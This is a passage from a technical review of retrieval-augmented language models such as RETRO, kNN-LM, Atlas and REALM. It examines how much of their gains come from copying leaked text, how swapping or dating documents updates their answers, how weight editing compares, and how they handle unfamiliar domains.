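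Developers can also train this resistance away. Longpre and colleagues added passages with altered names to the training data, treating the altered name as the correct answer, and the memorisation ratio on training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. With unaltered passages, accuracy rose from 32.9% to 40.0% on new questions with unfamiliar answers and from 21.4% to 25.8% on news questions. It fell from 70.9% to 64.9% on the training questions. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) uses the same kind of substitution to build a dataset for teaching models to follow their context. Such training helps when the documents are accurate, but it also rewards a model for repeating them when they are wrong.

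*Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) separates some of these effects by presenting each question in four ways, with no passage, with the original passage, with an altered version and with a passage that belongs to another question. Comparing the answers for the altered and original passages shows the effect of the changed fact, while the unrelated passage shows how much the answer shifts merely because text precedes the question. The passages come only in the prompt, but the same four conditions would work for RETRO, Atlas and matched models pretrained without retrieval.

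## How much of the gain is copying from overlapping text?

RETRO predicts text better with retrieval largely because many of the words it has to predict also appear in the passages it retrieves. Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023) rebuilt a small version of the model in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers* and found that almost all of the gain from retrieval came on such words. Some of this copying inflates test results because the test text had leaked into the datastore. But retrieval is also meant to allow some copying, since a model that takes a name from a document has to copy it.

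### Why leaked text helps a model that can search

Test text leaks into training data easily. A hundred websites may carry the same news agency report on Burnham's appointment, and if one copy ends up in a test set, others can remain in the training data. A parametric model gains a little from training on those copies, but each training step changes its weights only slightly, so it usually can't reproduce the report unless it has trained on it many times. A model with a datastore can retrieve a copy during the test and use the next sentence in that copy to make its prediction. Khandelwal and colleagues designed kNN-LM to do this by querying training examples directly at test time.

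Before training RETRO, Borgeaud and colleagues compared training documents with test documents by the runs of 13 tokens they contained. They removed every training document whose similarity to a test document was at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. This removes near-copies of whole documents but leaves in a long article that quotes three paragraphs of a test document.

To find out how much leakage remained, they split the test text into chunks of up to 64 tokens and retrieved the 10 closest neighbours of each chunk from the training data. They then calculated

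r(C) = s / m

where s is the longest run of consecutive tokens that chunk C shares with its neighbours, and m is the length of the chunk. A 64-token chunk that shares a run of 16 tokens has an r of 0.25, and a chunk that appears in full in the training data has an r of 1. Borgeaud and colleagues recalculated each model's score using only the chunks up to some limit α:

bits per byte(α) = Σ loss(C) / Σ bytes(C), summed over chunks with r(C) ≤ α

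With α at 1, this is the ordinary score. Lowering α removes more and more of the leaked text.

On web pages and on Wikitext103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, both RETRO and the parametric model did better with more overlap, and RETRO improved more. But RETRO still beat the parametric model on chunks that shared fewer than 8 consecutive tokens with their neighbours (α = 0.125). Borgeaud and colleagues took this as evidence that RETRO could generalise from retrieved text as well as copy it, and concluded that leakage explained only a modest fraction of its gains.

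However, their results vary greatly with the amount of overlap. The table compares the largest RETRO model with a parametric model of about the same size. Bits per byte and the logarithm of perplexity both measure average loss, so the percentages in the last column are comparable.

| Test text | Overlap with training data | Parametric model | RETRO | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext103 | Many chunks | Perplexity 10.65 | Perplexity 2.22 | 66% |
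| Web pages | Some | 0.78 bits per byte | 0.66 | 15% |
| Wikipedia articles from September 2021 | Almost none | 0.65 bits per byte | 0.61 | 6% |
| Summaries of news articles | Almost none | 0.52 bits per byte | 0.50 | 4% |

The gain on the last two is small but appears at every model size. It is hard for retrieval to help with the summaries, because they contain only information from the article the model has just read.

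Another experiment shows how large the effect of leakage can be. Borgeaud and colleagues trained a small model on Wikitext103, added retrieval, and then changed only the datastore. Test perplexity was 22.96 without retrieval, 18.97 with Wikipedia as the datastore, 14.95 with a tenth of RETRO's full datastore, and 3.92 with all of it. The last figure is equivalent to giving every correct token a probability of about 26%, compared with 4% without retrieval. No language model of that size could predict unseen encyclopedia articles so well. Borgeaud and colleagues had removed the Wikitext103 test articles from their Wikipedia data, but they acknowledged that overlapping text remained elsewhere and accounted for part of the result.

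### Sorting the gain token by token

Norlund and colleagues questioned the inference from chunks with little overlap, because a chunk that shares no run of 8 tokens with the retrieved text can still share many shorter runs, and the whole gain could come from these. To check, they trained their own version of the 425-million-parameter RETRO with a datastore of 52 billion tokens from public sources.

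They sorted tokens, not chunks. Each test token goes into a bucket Φ(n), where n is the length of the longest run that ends at that token and also appears in a retrieved neighbour. Tokens that appear in no neighbour go into Φ(0). Suppose the retriever finds "Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister on 20 July", and the test text is "In July Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister". Counting each word as one token, and with invented losses, the method gives:

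| Token | Longest matching run | Bucket | Loss without retrieval | Loss with retrieval | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In | none | Φ(0) | 2.5 | 2.6 | −0.1 |
| July | July | Φ(1) | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Burnham | Burnham | Φ(1) | 6.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| replaced | Burnham replaced | Φ(2) | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Starmer | Starmer | Φ(1) | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| as | Starmer as | Φ(2) | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| prime | Starmer as prime | Φ(3) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
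| minister | Starmer as prime minister | Φ(4) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The overlapping tokens account for the entire gain of 5.7. But the longest shared run is only four tokens, so a 64-token chunk with no longer match would have an r of 0.06, and Borgeaud and colleagues would have counted it as free of leakage.

In the real experiment, retrieval reduced the average loss by 11% over all the test text, by 42% on computer code and by 3% on Wikipedia. Code contains a lot of repeated text, which makes it easy to copy. On balance, retrieval made predictions slightly worse for tokens in Φ(0) and better in every other bucket, and from Φ(3) upwards it almost never hurt. At an overlap of five tokens, the model's loss was 6% of its loss on tokens with no overlap, which suggests that a few matching tokens were enough to make it start copying. Norlund and colleagues also found a sudden jump in the number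 of tokens with overlaps longer than 64, a sign that duplicated passages were common in their data.

They concluded that RETRO's gains come almost entirely from copying and that it may be less able to combine retrieved text with its own knowledge than Borgeaud and colleagues had thought. The evidence for copying is strong for long runs of matching tokens but weaker for short ones, because the method treats every match alike. Two neighbours contain up to 256 tokens, so common words such as "the" will often match by chance. "Burnham" also counts as an overlapping token in the example, although the datastore is meant to supply such names. The same is true of *Publishers Weekly* in RETRO's predictions for the article on *Great Circle*, where the model still had to recognise where the name belonged.

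The experiment was also much smaller than the original, with a datastore about 2.5% of the size of RETRO's and a model trained on only 6% of the documents in that datastore. Norlund and colleagues argue that model size should matter little, because Borgeaud and colleagues found a roughly constant gain from retrieval across model sizes, but they didn't test a larger model. They also lacked the resources to train a separate parametric model, so they compared RETRO with the same model with retrieval turned off. If training with retrieval had made that model worse at predicting text without it, the comparison would overstate the gain. This is probably a minor problem for average loss, because the original RETRO with retrieval off scored about the same as a parametric model.

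### Searching for shared words

If overlap drives the gain, a retriever that looks for shared words should increase it. Doostmohammadi, Norlund and colleagues (2023) tested this on a similar RETRO model in *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*. They first found that the gain on each chunk correlated more closely with the number of tokens shared with the retrieved text (rank correlation 0.49) than with similarity in meaning as measured by the retriever's vectors (0.33).

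Without retraining the model, they then replaced its retriever with BM25, which scores documents by the words they share with the query and gives more weight to rare words. Perplexity was 14.00 with retrieval off, 10.87 with the original retriever and 8.95 with BM25. This is better evidence than the correlation, because only the retrieved text changed. But the researchers measured only how well the model predicted existing text, so the result doesn't show that BM25 would improve its answers or its writing.

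### Overlap during training

Overlap also affects whether a model learns to use retrieved text at all. In *Studying the Role of Input-Neighbor Overlap in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Training Efficiency*, Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann (2025) added RETRO's retrieval components to a GPT model with 345 million parameters and trained ten versions of it. During training, each version received only neighbours that shared fewer than a set number of tokens with the 64-token chunk used as the search query. Overlap here is the total number of shared tokens, not the longest shared run. At test time, every version received neighbours with no limit on overlap.

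Versions limited to fewer than 32 shared tokens barely learned to use retrieval, and their perplexity stayed at 10 or above. With higher limits, perplexity eventually fell to about 5.6, though this took noticeably longer with a limit of 38 than with limits above that. After further training to follow instructions, the versions that had learned to use retrieval scored about twice as high on Natural Questions as those that had not. Practice at copying during training therefore seems to help models find answers in documents, which is more useful than completing duplicated web pages.

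A second experiment replaced one of the four retrieved chunks with a paraphrase of the query, written by the language model Llama 3 8B. The model being trained then reached its best perplexity after about 3,000 steps instead of 5,000. This perplexity was slightly worse, at 6.1, but scores on Natural Questions were about the same, at around 11% exact match. Unlike the paraphrases in the experiment by Samuel and colleagues, these restated the text before the passage that the model was predicting, so they may have helped mainly by making it reliably useful for the model to attend to the retrieved chunks.

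The 32-token threshold is not necessarily a general rule. When too few neighbours met an overlap limit, Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann filled the gap with zeros, so versions with low limits probably had less retrieved text to learn from as well as less overlap. They tested one small, already pretrained model, and they say it is unclear whether a RETRO trained from scratch would behave the same way.

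### Lower perplexity without better writing or reasoning

Since a few copied tokens can lower perplexity so much, a lower score does not necessarily mean that a model writes better. Wang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation*, gave a small GPT-2 model the first 100 tokens of 5,000 Wikipedia passages and had it write the next 150, with and without kNN-LM's retrieval. Retrieval had reduced the model's perplexity from 14.8 to 12.6, but the writing did not improve. One automatic measure of quality rose slightly, another stayed the same, and a third, the output's perplexity under GPT-3, got worse. The names in the text matched those in the original passages no better than before. Three English teachers and editors compared 45 pairs of continuations and preferred the version without retrieval 51% of the time.

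On the real Wikipedia text, kNN-LM improved the prediction of only 42% of tokens and worsened the other 58%. Perplexity can still fall because the gains are much larger than the losses. In this experiment the retrieved tokens had a weight of 0.25 and the model's own prediction a weight of 0.75. If the retrieved tokens give the correct word no probability at all, the loss rises by

−ln 0.75 = 0.29

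But suppose the model gives the correct word a probability of 0.01 and the retrieved tokens give it 0.9. The mixture then gives

0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.01 = 0.23

and the loss falls from 4.6 to 1.5. One such success makes up for more than ten failures. A reader of generated text doesn't average in this way, and slightly worse choices at most positions can cancel out a few excellent ones.

Retrieval also becomes less reliable as the model writes. The search query in a perplexity test is always human text, but during generation it contains more and more of the model's own output, which may resemble nothing in the datastore. Wang, Song and colleagues found that as the text grew longer, the retriever's probabilities spread out faster than the model's own.

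Training with retrieval did not solve the problem. The researchers also tested TRIME, a 247-million-parameter model that had learned to use retrieved tokens during training. Its external datastore reduced perplexity from 17.0 to 15.5, but automatic measures of writing quality were the same or slightly worse. They did not test RETRO, which reads whole passages instead of mixing in single tokens, but the matched comparison of RETRO and GPT by Wang, Ping and colleagues suggests a similar pattern. RETRO had lower perplexity than GPT but made almost as many entity errors with sampling.

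*Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* (Geng, Zhao and Rush, 2024) tested whether kNN-LM helps larger models with reasoning. The study added it to Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, using one datastore of general text and another of mathematics textbooks. Each datastore lowered perplexity on text of its own kind, and scores rose slightly on tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. Scores fell on most reasoning tests. Llama 2 solved 14.8% of a set of school mathematics problems without retrieval, 12.1% with the general datastore and 13.5% with the textbooks. Many of the other losses were under one point, so the evidence that kNN-LM doesn't help with reasoning is stronger than the evidence that it does harm.

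kNN-LM can retrieve text that matches the context but gives the wrong answer. Asked for the largest supermarket chain in the UK, a model correctly answered "Tesco" on its own but "Asda" with kNN-LM, because the datastore contained "Asda" after the words "supermarket giant". On a question that required adding up three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets, kNN-LM changed the correct answer of 11 to 10, because the retriever had found places where a number came next, but not the right number.

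Geng and colleagues then ensured that the correct answer was always among the retrieved tokens. On Natural Questions, the perplexity of the correct answers fell from 113 to 8.9, but the score rose only from 23.6 to 46.4. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, perplexity fell from 158 to 8.2 and the score rose from 25.1 to 49.9. Better retrieval clearly helps, but a model can assign the correct answer a much higher probability than before and still rank a wrong answer above it. These experiments used retrieval only at inference, with datastores of at most 610 million tokens.

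### Leaked exam questions

Leakage can also inflate question-answering scores when the datastore contains both a question and its answer. Atlas's developers looked for MMLU questions that shared a long run of words with a retrieved passage, at least 75% of the question's length, and checked the matches by hand. They estimated that 2.8% of the questions had leaked into their web data. Removing the suspect passages lowered Atlas's score by only 0.6 points.

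The small drop makes sense, because if Atlas had answered every leaked question correctly with the passage and 56% of them without it, removing the passages would have lowered its score by about 1.2 points. Leakage through the datastore therefore contributed little to Atlas's score on this test, even though overlap accounted for a large part of RETRO's gain in perplexity. The check could miss reworded questions, and it could not remove anything that T5 had memorised in its original pretraining.

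The problem is larger for current systems that search the live web. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested such agents on six medical and scientific benchmarks. Like Borgeaud and colleagues, they measured the longest run of text shared by a question and a retrieved page, and they also used a language model to judge whether the page gave away the answer. On MedMCQA, an older set of medical exam questions, the main agent they tested found leaked answers to nearly a quarter of the questions and answered over 95% of those correctly. They estimate that leakage raised scores by up to 4%, although their method assumes that leaked and unleaked questions are equally difficult.

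### When copying is the right thing to do

Whether copying is a flaw depends on what the test is meant to measure. Borgeaud and colleagues compared RETRO with models that had 25 times as many parameters. In a comparison of general ability like this one, a model should not get credit for finding a duplicate of the test page. But a programmer's assistant that searches the company's own code will also find near-copies in daily use, so the 42% reduction in loss on code could be a real benefit there.

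A model should copy when asked who holds an office, what a contract states or how a scene in *Hamlet* continues, because any departure from the source is likely to be an error. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, found that answers that copied more from the supplied documents contained fewer statements unsupported by those documents. They then trained a model to prefer answers with more copying. Their analysis suggests this training worked mainly by changing how much the model relied on its parametric knowledge.

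Copied words still have to answer the question, and neither Atlas's "Milan" (given as the capital of Sweden) nor kNN-LM's "Asda" did. The bucket method would count both as overlap, just as it counts "Burnham" when a model copies it from a report of the handover.

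## Can the model be updated by changing its documents?

Replacing a model's documents updates many of its answers if the new collection leaves out the old versions. When Atlas's 2017 Wikipedia index was replaced with one from 2020, its accuracy on facts that had changed rose from 1.5% to 53.1%, with no change to its weights. Results are much worse when a collection mixes current and outdated documents, as the web and most archives do. Developers can instead update a parametric model by training it further or editing its weights, but both methods tend to alter its answers about other facts.

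### One success and one failure in REALM

When Guu and colleagues gave REALM a newer Wikipedia snapshot, it could name Jennifer Lawrence as the founder of Excellent Cadaver but still answered "Thatcher" for the British prime minister. The older snapshot, from December 2018, could not supply Lawrence's name because the article on her company first appeared in 2019. With the newer one, from January 2020, the retriever found that article, even though it did not exist when the retriever was trained. "Lawrence" became REALM's top prediction, with a probability of 0.13, compared with 0.01 for the next name.

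"Thatcher", by contrast, was wrong for both snapshots, since Theresa May was prime minister in December 2018 and Boris Johnson in January 2020. So even before the swap, REALM was either not finding the right documents or not using them.

REALM can make this mistake even when it retrieves the right page, because it averages its predictions over several documents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one passage names Johnson and the retriever gives it a probability of 0.2. With that passage, the reader gives "Johnson" a probability of 0.9 and "Thatcher" 0.05. With the other passages it falls back on its weights and gives "Johnson" 0.05 and "Thatcher" 0.4. The averages are

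Johnson: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22

Thatcher: 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.33

The reader may have read the correct passage but still answered with the name stored in its weights, or the retriever may have missed the right page. Guu and colleagues give only the final answer, so we can't tell which happened.

The two examples suggest that adding a fact is easier than changing one. REALM's weights held no strong competing answer to "Lawrence", whereas pretraining had left a strong candidate answer for the prime minister's name. A good test of updating therefore needs questions whose old answers the model could already have learned.

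### Atlas in 2017 and 2020

Izacard and colleagues built such a test from TempLAMA, a collection of fill-in-the-blank questions whose answers change over time. They kept questions with different answers in 2017 and 2020, such as "Theo Walcott plays for ___", whose answer changed from Arsenal to Everton. This left 248 questions for training, 112 for development and 806 for testing.

Izacard et al. fine-tuned the 11-billion-parameter Atlas on the 2017 answers with a 2017 Wikipedia index, then tested it with that index and with one from 2020. They also fine-tuned it on the 2020 answers with the 2020 index and tested it with both. For comparison, they fine-tuned a closed-book T5 of the same size, which has no index to swap. The table gives exact match in percent.

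| Answers used in fine-tuning | Index at test time | Atlas, 2017 test | Atlas, 2020 test | T5, 2017 test | T5, 2020 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2017 | 57.7 | 1.5 | 12.1 | 2.9 |
| 2017 | 2020 | 10.2 | 53.1 | 12.1 | 2.9 |
| 2020 | 2017 | 50.1 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| 2020 | 2020 | 3.5 | 60.5 | 4.8 | 3.6 |

The first two rows differ only in the index, so they show the effect of the swap. The score rose for the new year and fell for the old one, as it should after a successful update. The third and fourth rows show that the swap also works backwards. A model fine-tuned on 2020 answers scores 50.1% on the 2017 test when it has the 2017 index.

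Swapping the index was not quite as good as fine-tuning on current answers. With the 2020 index, Atlas scored 53.1% on the 2020 test after training on 2017 answers and 60.5% after training on 2020 answers. It gave the outdated answer to 10.2% of the questions after training on 2017 answers, but to only 3.5% after training on 2020 answers. Some outdated answers may come from the new documents, because a 2020 article on Walcott still mentions Arsenal as a former club. But the index is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from fine-tuning. T5 also gave the 2017 answer more often after training on 2017 answers (12.1%) than after training on 2020 answers (4.8%), so the older answers seem to have encouraged it to use facts already in its weights. The same could have happened in Atlas.

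T5 did badly on the 2020 test even after training on 2020 answers, probably because its pretraining text was from before 2020. A few hundred examples can teach a model what kind of answer to give, but they don't include which club each of 806 other players or officials has joined.

This experiment isolates the effect of the swap well, but not the effect of pretraining with retrieval. T5 had no documents, so its low scores show only that a closed-book model can't benefit from a new index. The experiment didn't include a T5 pretrained without retrieval but fine-tuned with the same retriever and passages as Atlas, which might update just as well. RAG, which got its retriever only in fine-tuning, also changed most of its answers about world leaders when Lewis and colleagues changed its index.

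### When a newer index lowers the score

A more recent index can also reduce a model's measured accuracy. Izacard and colleagues fine-tuned Atlas on Natural Questions separately with each of five Wikipedia snapshots from different dates, so they did not swap the index of an already fine-tuned model.

| Training examples | Dec. 2017 | Dec. 2018 | Aug. 2019 | Dec. 2020 | Dec. 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
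| 64 | 44.7 | 45.1 | 44.1 | 44.0 | 41.3 |
| Full training set | 63.2 | 64.0 | 62.4 | 61.1 | 59.6 |

The December 2018 snapshot did best because it was closest to when Google collected the questions, many of which concern the 2018 World Cup. The accepted answers date from the same period. One question is when Ireland last beat England at Twickenham, and the accepted answer is 2018. Ireland won there again in 2022, so a model with a later index could give an up-to-date answer and be marked wrong.

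The lower scores therefore don't necessarily mean that the newer snapshots made Atlas less accurate about the world, but they make it harder to compare systems. Atlas scored 60.4% with its usual index, which combined the December 2021 snapshot with web text. Replacing this index with the 2018 snapshot alone raised the score by 3.6 points, with no change to pretraining.

### Old and new versions in the same datastore

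Izacard and colleagues replaced the old Wikipedia with the new one, but many datastores have to keep old documents alongside new ones. A news archive keeps past reports, and a lawyer may need both the current version of a statute and the one in force five years ago.

Gade and Jetcheva (2024) tested Atlas on such a collection in *It's About Time*. Their datastore held about 50,000 short, dated passages on tennis matches at the four grand slam tournaments from 1978 to 2019. They asked 128 questions about the 2019 tournaments, such as who won the US Open women's final, in two versions. One version gave each question a date in 2019 and the other gave it a date in 2020, before the next tournament, so the right answers were the same.

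After fine-tuning on 64 examples, Atlas answered 74.7% of questions correctly with the 2019 dates but only 40.9% with the 2020 dates. It ranked the right passage first for 54% of questions with the 2019 dates and 24% with the 2020 dates, although the right passage was in the top five for 63% of questions in both versions. Atlas had apparently been relying on the year "2019" appearing in both the question and the passage. It could not work out that a match in September 2019 was the most recent one as of 1 January 2020.

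Their modified system, TempRALM, adds a time score to the retriever's similarity score:

time score = 1 / (date of question − date of passage)

TempRALM rescales the time scores to have the same average and spread as the similarity scores, then adds the two. It also excludes any passage dated later than the question. With 64 training examples, it scored 75.8% on the questions dated 2019 and 68.4% on those dated 2020, without new pretraining or a new index.

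Tennis results suit this method unusually well because every passage has a clear date and the questions always concern the latest tournament. Gade and Jetcheva first tried ordinary Wikipedia pages, but the model did poorly because it was hard to connect events with their dates. A preference for recent passages would also make it harder to answer questions about older tournaments, such as who won Wimbledon in 1990.

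Without dates, a retriever has little basis for choosing the current version of a document over an old one. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes a limit from 30 days to 60 days. The two versions use nearly the same words, so their vectors are almost equally close to a question about the limit. In *VersionRAG*, Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues (2025) found that recording which version replaced which, and searching only the relevant versions, improved accuracy by 21 to 47 points over ordinary retrieval. They tested this on software documentation and amended British legislation.

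In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured the problem on a larger scale with successive Wikipedia snapshots. They built a search engine that held the current and older versions of each article. Its top five results included a current document for 87% of questions and an outdated one for 88%. When they made it favour recent documents, the share with an outdated document fell to 50%, but the share with a current one also fell, to 70%.

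They then gave language models one current passage and two irrelevant ones, and added an outdated passage. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer counts as zero.

| Model | No outdated passage | Outdated passage, most relevant first | Outdated passage, newest first | Outdated passage, oldest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.7 | 66.2 | 78.6 | 54.4 |
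| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.5 | 49.1 | 44.4 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.1 | 33.8 | 4.9 | 48.3 |

The models did this badly even though the prompt contained the current date, the date of each passage and an instruction to prefer the most recent information. The order of the passages also had a large effect, but the best order differed between models. The largest model did best with the newest passage first, while the Qwen model did best with it last.

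An outdated document can also make a model give a wrong answer to a question it would otherwise answer correctly. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 cases in which official guidance had changed in medicine, law, software or online platform rules. For example, doctors used to prescribe beta-blockers routinely after certain heart attacks. Given one genuine but outdated document, a Llama model switched to a wrong answer on 30% of the questions it had answered correctly without documents, and a Qwen model did so on 37%. These figures rose to 66% and 75% when the prompt told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their existing knowledge. In a separate test, an outdated document overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

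The models followed current documents in 97% to 100% of trials, so they were not ignoring them, but they had difficulty judging whether a document still applied. To test this directly, Ahmed and colleagues took 50 of the changes and showed each model the same old document twice, changing only the date of the question so that the guidance was valid the first time and out of date the second. Dates alone made little difference to the answers. But when the prompt stated when the guidance had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly in all 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in at least 47. Smaller models improved less.

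The date a document stopped being valid is therefore more useful than the date it was published. A report that names Starmer as prime minister is wrong because Burnham has since replaced him, not because it is old. A datastore could record such end dates, but someone has to supply them. Ahmed and colleagues also tried ranking recent documents higher, which reduced the share of overturned answers by only 4.6 to 10 points. With this method, wrong dates could move outdated documents up the ranking.

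Atlas is the only model in these studies that was pretrained with retrieval; the others received documents only at inference. Like the others, it failed when the dates mattered. Pretraining could in principle teach a model to compare versions, but none of these studies tests that.

### Updating a parametric model with more training

The simplest alternative is continued pretraining, in which a developer trains an existing model on newer text. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) did this with six open models of one to eight billion parameters, using educational web pages crawled after each model's original training data ended. They then tested the models with true-or-false and multiple-choice questions based on daily news.

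Five of the six models improved on questions about events after their original cutoff. The average gain in F1 was 0.043 and the largest was 0.09. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and here weights each possible answer equally. Average accuracy on 13 general tests stayed within 0.01 of the original for every model. Six billion tokens of carefully selected text worked about as well as 40 billion tokens chosen less strictly. The whole study ran on one server with eight H200 GPUs.

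The averages hide many changes in both directions. On true-or-false questions about recent events, the model that improved most, OLMo2-7B, corrected 25.3% of its answers but got another 13.1% wrong that it had previously got right. Across 191 comparisons, Öncel and colleagues found the relationship

newly wrong = 0.60 × newly right + 0.025

where both quantities are shares of all the questions. If a model corrects 20% of its answers, the formula predicts that it will lose 14.5%, for a net gain of 5.5 points. If it corrects less than about 6%, the formula predicts a net loss.

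Some of these changes don't reflect facts learned or forgotten, because a model that guesses on true-or-false questions will often change its answer after any further training. OLMo2-7B also improved more on true-or-false questions about events before its cutoff (16.7 points) than on those about events after it (12.2 points). The researchers attribute such gains mainly to older pages that reappear in new crawls, which also help to protect existing knowledge. A developer can't choose which facts the model learns this way. Training on text from August 2026 makes "Burnham" more probable but doesn't guarantee that the model will learn the name.

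Updating an index is more predictable, but it also has drawbacks. Encoding all of Wikipedia takes hours, although later updates require encoding only new or changed passages if the document encoder stays fixed. Unlike a parametric model, the system also has to search and read the documents every time it answers.

Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, compared retrieval with further training on the same facts. They collected about 506,000 questions from changes to Wikidata, a public database of facts, between February and July 2024, and applied the changes in eight batches to five models with about seven or eight billion parameters each. Retrieval gave by far the best results, though answering took up to twice as long. With it, the models answered the original questions almost perfectly, and 79% correctly after another model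 had reworded them.

However, their datastore made retrieval easier than usual because it paired the questions with their answers, which documents rarely do. For the original questions, the system only had to find an exact match.

For further training, they used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. It worked well for roughly the first 100,000 changes, after which the model increasingly lost earlier facts. Averaging the new weights with those from previous batches largely prevented this loss. This was the best option they tested for a system where running a search with every answer is impractical.

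### Editing facts directly in the weights

Weight editing tries to change one fact without retraining the model. ROME, or rank-one model editing, adds the product of two vectors to one of the model's weight matrices:

new W = W + u vᵀ

The vector v makes the change apply mainly when the text mentions a particular subject, such as the United Kingdom's prime minister, and u pushes the model's output towards the new answer. The edit is small and quick, but v never singles out one subject perfectly, so every edit also slightly changes the matrix's output for other inputs.

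These side effects build up. When Thede and colleagues applied the Wikidata changes one after another, ROME and two related methods ruined the model within a few hundred edits. WISE, which stores its edits in separate copies of weights, avoided this collapse but was no better than the unedited model after 10,000 edits. Ordinary LoRA training did better than all of these methods. Wikidata produced more than 100,000 usable changes in one month, so methods that fail after a few hundred can't keep a general-purpose model current.

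An edited model may also fail to use the new fact in its reasoning. For example, a model trained to name Burnham as the British prime minister may still give Starmer's year of birth when asked when the prime minister was born. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested this with 213 two-step questions in which the first step depends on a changed fact and the second on something the model already knew. After fine-tuning, three models stated the new facts correctly 97% to 100% of the time, but they answered only about 30% of the two-step questions correctly. With their original facts, they had answered just over half correctly.

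Shi traced the failure to where the new fact ends up in the network. To answer the second step, the model uses its internal representation of the person or place from the first step, starting in its middle layers. Fine-tuning teaches the model to produce the new name near the output, but in most cases the representation stays closer to that of the old person or place than the new one. When Shi replaced it with the representation the model forms when it reads the new name, most of the lost accuracy returned.

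The proposed method, LEGIBLE, therefore adds two terms to the usual training objective:

loss = L_LM + w × (L_read + L_keep)

L_LM is the ordinary prediction loss. L_read measures the distance between the model's representation of a description, such as "the prime minister of the United Kingdom", and its representation of the new name. L_keep penalises changes to the model's representation of the same description for other subjects, such as the prime ministers of other countries, and w sets the weight of both terms. The last two columns of the table show how many of the model's correct answers about facts of the same kind stayed correct after the edit.

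| Model | Two-step, original facts | Two-step, fine-tuned | Two-step, LEGIBLE | Similar facts kept, fine-tuned | Similar facts kept, LEGIBLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 30% | 71% | 42% | 66% |
| Llama-3-8B | 51% | 30% | 62% | 26% | 46% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52% | 30% | 63% | 33% | 62% |

LEGIBLE more than doubled accuracy on the two-step questions, but the models still lost between 34% and 54% of the similar facts. Correcting a model's answer about Britain's prime minister could make it wrong about another country's. Shi also trained a separate set of LoRA weights for each test case, so these results don't show what would happen after thousands of edits to the same model.

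ROME has a similar difficulty with two-step questions. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) explains that the model may look up the second fact in an earlier layer than the one that holds the edited fact, in which case the edit comes too late. Writing the fact into several layers nearly doubled accuracy compared with a single edit, a gain of 15.5 points, but affected more unrelated facts and made the model's text less natural.

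Retrieval does not solve this problem by itself. In the Wikidata experiment, one two-step question asks who makes the product that the podcast is named after. The answer is Apple, but the question never mentions the iPod, so the retriever has little to connect it with the second fact, that Apple makes the iPod. The retriever found both facts for only about 10% of such questions, and even then the models usually failed to combine them. A full Wikipedia snapshot might do better, because Wikipedia's editors often spell out the consequences of a change in several articles. The index swap with Atlas doesn't show whether it would, because it tested only single-step questions.

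## Does retrieval help on unfamiliar domains?

Retrieval usually helps a language model with unfamiliar text or questions if the datastore contains relevant material. In a 2023 experiment, a model trained mostly on code and legal text closed about 90% of its average gap to a more broadly trained model once it could search text from each new domain. When the datastore has little useful text, the benefit can shrink to 1% or 2%. Most of this evidence comes from models that were given retrieval only after pretraining, so it can't show that pretraining with retrieval makes a model more robust.

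"Unfamiliar domain" can mean several things. Suppose a hospital wants to use a model that learned from Wikipedia:

- **New text, old datastore:** the model has to predict clinical notes but can still search only Wikipedia.
- **New text, new datastore:** the hospital lets the model search its past notes.
- **New questions:** doctors ask kinds of questions that the training data did not include, although the datastore has the answers.
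- **Retriever failure:** the retriever learned to match ordinary questions with encyclopedia articles, and it can't find the right note among thousands of abbreviations.

A model can do well in one of these cases and badly in another, so each needs its own test.

### New text with the old datastore

For RETRO's September 2021 Wikipedia test, Borgeaud and colleagues chose 23 articles that were newer than the datastore, on subjects such as Hurricane Ida, the tennis player Emma Raducanu and the drift-barrier hypothesis in genetics. The table gives the results in bits per byte, where lower is better.

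| Size of RETRO | Parametric model | RETRO, retrieval off | RETRO, retrieval on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 172 million | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| 425 million | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| 7.5 billion | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

Retrieval reduced the loss by 6% to 7% at every size. The gain came from having documents during the test. With retrieval off, RETRO was no better than the parametric model, so pretraining with documents had not made its weights more robust to new articles.

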